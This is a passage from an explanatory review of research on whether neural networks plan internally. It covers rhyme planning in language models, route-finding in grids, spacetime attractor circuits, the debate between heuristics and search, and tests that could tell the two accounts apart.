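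Smaller models sometimes fail even when they can compute the later word. In another task, the prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and the model had to continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could compute the number but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights also have planning features, but far fewer of them are active when the models wrongly produce "a". Amplifying those features improved the answers, so these models probably have an early form of the same mechanism.

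To test longer plans, the researchers returned to couplets and gave the models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60 per cent of them. Its features for rhyming sounds are active at the end of the first line, but it writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of the second line, other features detect that the line is about to finish, and attention retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line.

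In the larger models, suppressing the features for one rhyme and amplifying those for another changed the rhyme as intended about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, so the researchers tested whether these words prepared for the new ending. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, then asked the model to finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme for either line. The intervention had changed the earlier words without making them lead better into the new rhyme, so there was forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

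A few couplets did show planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers injected such features into the openings of children's stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase around the chosen word. But the effect depended heavily on the strength of the injection, and few outputs made sense and contained the word with a fitting lead-in.

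*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025), a study of artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, reports that how far ahead a model plans also depends on what it is writing. The study found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't end up using, much as Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit".

### Where the rhyme is stored, and whether the model uses it

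Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models also store a rhyme at the line break. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the rhyming word much better from activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the new line. This advantage grew with model size.

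To test whether the models use this information, the researchers used pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations from the second line into the first and counted how often the model's continuation rhymed with the second line instead. The table shows the results of patching all layers at one position.

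| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations (per cent) | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme information encoded at the line break. The other models encode the rhyme there too, but they keep using the last word of the first line as they write. A model can therefore hold information about a future word at a position where that information has almost no effect on the output.

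In Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word's activations in the early layers changes the rhyme, but this largely stops working around layer 30. Changing the activations at the line break starts to work at about the same depth. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads copy produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent from replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. They used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

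The handover in Gemma is weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" features in Haiku. The first line determines the rhyme sound, and the heads may only be moving that information to a position where it is easy to use. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success and didn't test whether the model had chosen a particular word or written the line to fit it.

Small models don't seem to plan the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Haiku intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one set of tests on Gemma 2, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and keeps the old rhyme.

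In case that test used the wrong features, Jacopin also replaced the line break's entire state, in every layer, with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not a refutation of it, because Haiku is a much larger model.

### A sequence of moves

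In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on planning routes through grids between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares. This is a much larger task than planning a word. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, including the walls, the agent and the goal. The model wrote some reasoning, chose one move, and then did the same with the updated grid.

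On 7 × 7 grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. But in grids with a key and no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that it associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

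They then looked for a map of the grid in the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They used a small nonlinear probe to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a linear probe did far worse. The nonlinear probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much less reliable at identifying walls.

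To relate this map to behaviour, the researchers computed the shortest routes on the decoded grid at each step. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded grid, slightly fewer than on the real one. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map, not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but in open areas two of the four moves are often equally good, so some of the errors would be optimal on the decoded grid by chance.

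Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because routes often continue in a straight line and a rough idea of the goal's direction would be enough. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 per cent, but the decoded map became less accurate and sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. The model therefore seems to start with a coarse map and a little information about its route, and to settle on its next move largely while it writes.

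The causal evidence is weaker still. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in all layers at once, for example at the tokens that describe the grid, did change the move. But that is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it barely tests whether the model has an internal plan. The experiments show that the activations contain information about upcoming moves, but not that the model uses a stored sequence of moves to act.

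### One mechanism or many

The Haiku experiments come closest to retargeting a language model's planning. The feature for "green" came from one poem and worked in others, where the model built new lines around the word, sometimes losing the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "Claude", the model's original second line rhymed, but with the "green" feature switched on it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The feature therefore works as a goal specification of the form "end the line with this word", which could in principle apply to a large vocabulary. The 25-poem test covered two words and gives no evidence that the same mechanism could plan a route or a proof.

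Hanna and Ameisen think that the Qwen3 models have separate planning abilities for different tasks. Some of the circuits share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate others that prepare for it, but the preparation is specific to the task. A model may learn to plan for "an accountant" but not for a couplet because choosing the right article reduces its training error more often. This is nearly the opposite of general-purpose search, which would use a single process for both.

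GPT-OSS-20B's success with the key and the door shows that a model can follow new rules described in words in the prompt and find a subgoal. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move, so its success doesn't show that one internal planner handles both the old and new rules. A model that accepts almost any goal as text could still use different methods for different goals and do much of its planning in writing.

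The models whose internals these studies examined are all smaller or older than the strongest systems of late 2026. Xu and colleagues measured a limit of seven steps on star-shaped graphs for the more recent GPT-5.4, using only its answers. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that larger models will plan more, but size can't be the only factor, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the rhyme at the line break while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does.

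The training method may also affect how much a model plans. In ordinary pre-training, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct word before it has to predict "accountant", so poor preparation does little harm to its predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from whatever it has written.

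## How the parts could work together, and how to test for it

None of the networks described so far combines all the proposed parts in a planner that serves many kinds of goals, so the algorithm below is hypothetical. It shows one way the parts could fit together and what would happen if one failed.

### One combined algorithm

The planner works in five steps:

1. It receives the current state and the goal.
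2. An abstraction proposes subgoals, which split the problem into legs.
3. The planner looks for a stored solution to each leg.
4. It searches for the legs that have none, and a heuristic decides which moves to try.
5. It joins the legs and runs the whole plan through its world model. If the plan fails, it goes back to an earlier step.

Steps 3 and 4 take each subgoal in turn as their goal.

On the 25-square map, the waypoints A4, C5 and E4 split the trip from A1 to E1 into four legs of three moves, which cut the number of sequences to try from 531,441 to 108. Suppose the planner has stored the two legs next to the gap, A4 to C5 and C5 to E4, because many trips use them. It then has to search only the other two legs, which have 27 sequences each. A heuristic that discards one of the three possible moves at each step would reduce that to 2³ = 8 sequences per leg.

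| Parts in use | Sequences to try, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 531,441 |
| Waypoints | 108 |
| Waypoints and two stored legs | 54 |
| Waypoints, two stored legs and a heuristic | 16 |

The table leaves out the work of choosing the waypoints, looking up the stored legs and computing the heuristic. Step 5 also requires checking 12 moves.

### When a part fails

The stored leg from C5 to E4 goes right, right and up. If a new wall appears between D5 and E5, this leg is out of date, and the check in step 5 fails at the eighth move of the plan. The planner then searches the leg again and finds the route through D4. This takes at most eight more sequences, for a total of at most 24.

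If the gap moves to row 1, no three-move sequence connects C5 to E4, so the planner has to go back to step 2 and drop C5 as a waypoint. But if a second gap opens in row 1 and the old one stays open, every stored leg still works, and the planner returns its 12-move route even though the trip now takes only four moves. The check misses the shorter route because it only tests whether stored solutions still work, not whether they are still the best.

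**A misleading heuristic.** Suppose the heuristic measures the distance to E1 when it should measure the distance to the next waypoint. Every move down from A1 leads away from E1, so the heuristic discards the only moves that lead to A4. The planner tries up to eight sequences without success and then has to repeat the leg with all 27, which raises the total from 16 to 43. A heuristic that only changed the order of the search would not have discarded the solution.

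**A waypoint that blocks a later leg.** Now suppose stepping on A4 closes the gap permanently. Each leg still looks fine by itself, and the plan fails only at the seventh move, when the agent tries to go through the gap. If the planner searches the third leg again, it tries 27 sequences and finds nothing, because the cause is four moves earlier. It has to replace A4 with another waypoint, such as B3, and search for the two legs on either side of it. The total is then 16 + 27 + 16 = 59.

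This is still a tiny fraction of 531,441, but the planner needs a way to trace the failure to A4. If its abstraction doesn't represent whether the gap is open, it has no basis for choosing B3 over the alternatives.

Backtracking uses up layers, and a network has a fixed number of them, though a language model can start again in the text it writes. The Sokoban network weakens a blocked route by spreading negative values back along it, while other routes keep growing. A network could go further and let the goal, the map and every step of the plan constrain one another at the same time.

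### A circuit that settles on a whole path

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, describe a circuit that does this, called a spacetime attractor. The paper was a 2025 preprint before eLife published it with reviews. Their theory is about the prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning, but they also trained artificial networks on the same tasks and looked for the circuit inside them.

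An attractor network's activity settles into one of a set of stable patterns. In the spacetime attractor, each stable pattern is a path. Each neuron represents a particular place after a particular number of moves, such as "on C5 after one move". Neurons for neighbouring places at consecutive times excite each other, and neurons for different places at the same time inhibit each other. The connections therefore contain a copy of the map for every step of the plan.

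The goal enters as a reward for each place at each future time. For example, if someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for four hours from now, the "in two hours" neurons receive a reward at the restaurant and the "in four hours" neurons receive one at the cinema.

Once the circuit has settled, and leaving out noise, the activity *r* of the neuron for place *i* after δ moves satisfies

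*r*(*i*, δ) ∝ exp(β*R*(*i*, δ)) · Σ *r*(*j*, δ − 1) · Σ *r*(*k*, δ + 1).

*R* is the reward and β its strength. The first sum runs over the places *j* from which the agent can move to *i*, and the second over the places *k* that it can reach from *i*. The three factors are multiplied, so a place stays in the plan only if it has support from both the step before and the step after.

For example, a three-move trip on the 25-square map could go from C4 to D4, on the other side of the wall. In a simplified version, the first and last squares are fixed, the squares in between carry no reward, and each round replaces all the old values. Before the first round, every square is equally likely after one move and after two.

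| Square after one move | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C5 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1 |

In the first round, the neurons for the first move rule out every square that isn't next to C4. Of the squares left, B4 is slightly ahead because it has the most neighbours. The neurons for the second move rule out every square that isn't next to D4, which leaves D3, D5 and E4. In the second round, C5 is the only candidate for the first move that connects to any of these three, so the circuit settles on C5 and then D5. It never tries a complete route through B4 and then backtracks. The actual circuit changes its values much more gradually, over hundreds of small updates.

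After each move, the plan shifts forward one step, so the place planned for two moves ahead becomes the place planned for the next move.

### Tasks that change over time

Jensen and colleagues tested the circuit on four tasks in mazes of 4 × 4 squares, with plans of up to six moves. In the first task, the goal was always in the same place. In the second, it moved between trials, and in the third it also moved during a trial. In the fourth, the reward landscape task, every square had a random reward between −1 and +1 at every time step, and the agent had to collect as much reward as possible.

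Jensen and colleagues compared their circuit, the spacetime attractor, with two standard methods. One learned a single value for each square, which works only as long as the rewards stay the same. The other used a table of how often the agent would later occupy each square if it moved at random. This method could adapt to a new goal between trials, but it couldn't intercept a moving goal at the right moment because the table averages over time. They found that only the spacetime attractor could handle tasks in which rewards changed within a trial.

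They concede that this advantage comes partly from how the circuit describes the problem. The other methods could also treat "C5 after one move" and "C5 after two moves" as different states. A table of future occupancy would then probably handle a moving goal well, though it would be much larger and might still fail in the reward landscape.

Longer plans are harder because the signal from the goal gets weaker as it passes from step to step. If the reward is too strong by comparison, the circuit may settle on an impossible path that jumps straight from the start to the goal. In 10 × 10 mazes without noise, the circuit reliably planned 15 moves and sometimes 30, but only when the reward input began at the earliest time the agent could reach the goal, which required knowing the distance in advance.

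A two-level version comes closer to the combined algorithm. Jensen and colleagues divided a 16 × 16 maze into 16 regions and used one spacetime attractor to plan a sequence of regions. A second attractor received the border of the next region as its goal and planned the individual moves. Together, the two attractors could plan a 40-move trip. The researchers chose the regions themselves, so the example shows how subgoals could work in such a circuit, but not how a network would learn good ones.

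### What trained networks learned

To find out whether training would produce this circuit, the researchers trained recurrent networks with 800 units on the reward landscape task. They taught the networks to output the best next move and penalized large weights and high activity. The training objective didn't include later moves. The networks received the rewards only during a planning period before the first move, so they had to remember whatever they would need.

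The trained networks resembled the hand-built circuit in several ways:

- Linear probes could read the agent's location at each future step, even when the agent's current square was one that the probe hadn't seen in its training.
- A probe trained to read the location two steps ahead at one point in a trial also worked at other points, so the plan shifts forward as the agent moves.
- The connections between consecutive steps closely matched the maze, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation with other mazes was 0.72.

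The last comparison matters because all the mazes have the same squares and differ only in their walls, so even the wrong maze gives a fairly high correlation.

Another experiment used a maze with two good paths, and the network settled on the slightly better one. Weakly stimulating a single place on the other path changed nothing, but stronger stimulation made the network switch to that entire path, including steps the researchers hadn't stimulated. This is good evidence that the steps of the plan constrain one another. The network went back to the better path when the stimulation ended, whereas the hand-built circuit could stay on the worse one.

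Other networks received a different maze in every trial, with the walls as an input, and performed nearly as well as networks trained on a single maze. They represented moves, such as "from C5 to D5 after two steps", instead of places, and an input that signalled a wall suppressed the moves through it. The weights therefore held a general map of possible moves, and the activations adapted it to the current maze, so a stored map can remain usable when the walls change if the network can switch parts of it off.

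Jensen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the same mechanism could handle a key and a locked door, with "being at the key" enabling a later move through the door.

Whether a network learned goal-agnostic planning depended on its training task. Networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve single-goal tasks. Networks trained only on single-goal tasks failed in the reward landscape, and most didn't represent each step of the plan, even when the goal changed from trial to trial. Varying the goal was therefore not enough to produce the general circuit. The solutions learned from single-goal tasks used smaller weights and less activity.

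The trained networks accept any set of rewards over 16 squares and six moves, which is a broad class of goals. But as with forward-backward representations, the reward for a square can't depend on where the agent has already been. The networks also learned from examples of optimal behaviour. Jensen and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to give similar results but haven't tried it.

### The reviewers' reservations

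One of the two eLife reviewers of the paper's first version suspected that the reward inputs leave the network little planning to do, since they already specify what is valuable at every future time. The network might then only have to process a sequence that is present in its input.

This objection is fair for the task with the moving goal, where the input contains the goal's entire route. It is less convincing for the reward landscape, because the best squares at successive times usually aren't next to each other. The network has to find a path that connects good squares, and its moves depended more on the total reward to come than on the next reward. But the objection does show that the circuit relies on something else to work out what will be valuable and when, which is a large part of solving many real problems.

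Both reviewers also questioned whether the circuit is an attractor network, because it wasn't clear that a plan would persist without constant input. The trained networks kept their plans after the reward input ended, though only for the six moves of a trial. The connections and the stimulation experiment support the claim that the network computes a path from the map and the rewards, which matters more here than whether "attractor" is the right word.

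One reviewer thought the most important limitation might be that the plans were short and each step had few options. The reviewer also asked whether networks would develop some code for future steps in any fixed-length task, even without this planning mechanism. That is less likely, because the networks trained on simpler tasks also had trials of up to six moves and mostly didn't develop such a code.

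### Special-purpose rules

A large collection of rules, each for a particular kind of situation, could produce the same behaviour on familiar tasks. On the 25-square map, the simple rule about heading for the gap is enough. A network for a more complicated environment might have thousands of such rules.

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov suggested that training with limited compute might well lead to a "diffuse bundle of heuristics". In Jensen and colleagues' simpler tasks, the penalty on weights and activity created the same pressure on a small scale, favouring solutions with smaller weights and less activity wherever they were good enough. The Craftax agent, which seemed to have a collection of reflexes, also fits this account better than it fits the combined algorithm.

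The difference between the two accounts is gradual. As the planner in the example stores more legs, the number of sequences it has to try (without the heuristic) falls from 108 to 81, 54, 27 and finally 0, when it only has to choose the waypoints. If it also stores the waypoints for each pair of start and goal, it has become a table, although no single step replaced planning with rules.

A collection of rules can also become a planner if it has enough rules that work for many subgoals and rules that choose between those subgoals. For example, a rule that reduces the distance to any given square is more general than "go to C5", and further rules could choose which square to give it.

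*Searching for Searching for Search*, a post about looking for search inside networks, similarly concludes that selection and control would both look like piles of heuristics inside a network. The distinction comes from Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher. A selection process can generate and evaluate many options before it chooses one, while a control process, such as a thermostat, produces a single response. But one could also describe the thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". And a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics, because a forward pass has a limited number of steps.

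Asking how much a network computes for each new problem, and for which goals, is therefore more useful than asking whether it "really" plans. Unlike general rules, rules for particular situations also grow in number with the variety of the problems. The planning and stored-rule accounts should predict different behavior on problems that no stored rule covers.

### What each account predicts

| Test | The combined planner | Special-purpose rules |
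|---|---|---|
| New goals in a known environment | Reaches them, even if they require new combinations of familiar legs | Reach goals that resemble those in training, but are unreliable on others |
| A changed environment with old goals | Makes mistakes where stored solutions are out of date, but finds new routes if its input shows the change | Repeat the old behaviour unless a rule happens to respond to the change |
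| Extra computation | Solves more problems, mainly those with unfamiliar legs | Improve little once the relevant rules have run |
| Removal of stored knowledge | Needs more time, but can replace the missing solutions by searching | Fail in the situations that the removed rules covered, even with more time |
| Exchange of the goal representation | Changes its subgoals and its moves after a single edit | Need different edits in different situations, or change only some of their moves |
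| Larger problems | Needs more time as the number of unfamiliar legs grows | Fail beyond the sizes seen in training, unless a rule works at any size |

The first test is the easiest to run, but a general rule can pass it, as the rule about the gap does on the map. If the gap moves to row 2, the old rule still leads to C5, while a planner should find the new route if the network's input shows the walls. If the input doesn't show the change, even a perfect planner would fail.

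Extra computation helped the Sokoban network solve more levels, but a network that applies rules one after another can also benefit from more steps. Comparing which problems improve is more informative. If the combined account is right, extra computation should barely help on a trip made up of four stored legs and should help most on a trip with no stored legs.

This test gives a sharper result when combined with the removal of stored knowledge. In the example, deleting the two stored legs doubles the work from 16 sequences to 32. A planner with just enough time for 16 should start to fail on this trip and recover when given twice as much time. A collection of rules shouldn't recover with more time, because it has no way to rebuild the deleted knowledge.

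In the trained spacetime networks, the connections between consecutive steps are the world model, so deleting the connection from C5 to D5 would make the gap unusable however long the network ran, even though the network plans. A removal test therefore needs a network in which researchers can damage a stored route and leave the map intact. It also needs a comparison with equally large damage elsewhere, since almost any network gets worse if enough of it is deleted.

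The most direct test of whether a planner is goal-agnostic is to swap its goal. As the maze network showed, a change of destination doesn't rule out simple rules, so a better test would also check the subgoals. If researchers replace E1 with A5 in a network that follows the combined algorithm, the subgoals C5 and E4 should disappear from its plan along with the old goal. If only the next move changes, the edit probably affected something downstream of the goal representation. *Searching for Searching for Search* adds that many processes that could be called search may not have a consistent objective, in which case there would be no goal representation to swap.

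Testing a network on larger problems can wrongly suggest that it plans or that it doesn't. The Blocksworld network solved larger problems without searching, while the Sokoban network does search but failed on long corridors because the activations representing its plans weakened. Failure on a large problem is therefore weak evidence against planning, unless the network also fails when its activations are strong enough and it has enough time.

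The overridden solutions in chess are another reason not to judge planning by the final move alone. Researchers would have to examine the activations as well as the behaviour for every test in the table.

*Searching for Searching for Search* suggests a way to make this easier, though its author doubts that looking for search is worthwhile at all. Researchers could look for the individual operations that make up a search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options. The work on the Sokoban network succeeded in roughly this way. But the same computation can fit more than one description. For example, merging two options is equivalent to changing one and eliminating the other. Two researchers could therefore agree on every weight and still expect different behaviour in a new environment, and only a test there would show who was right.
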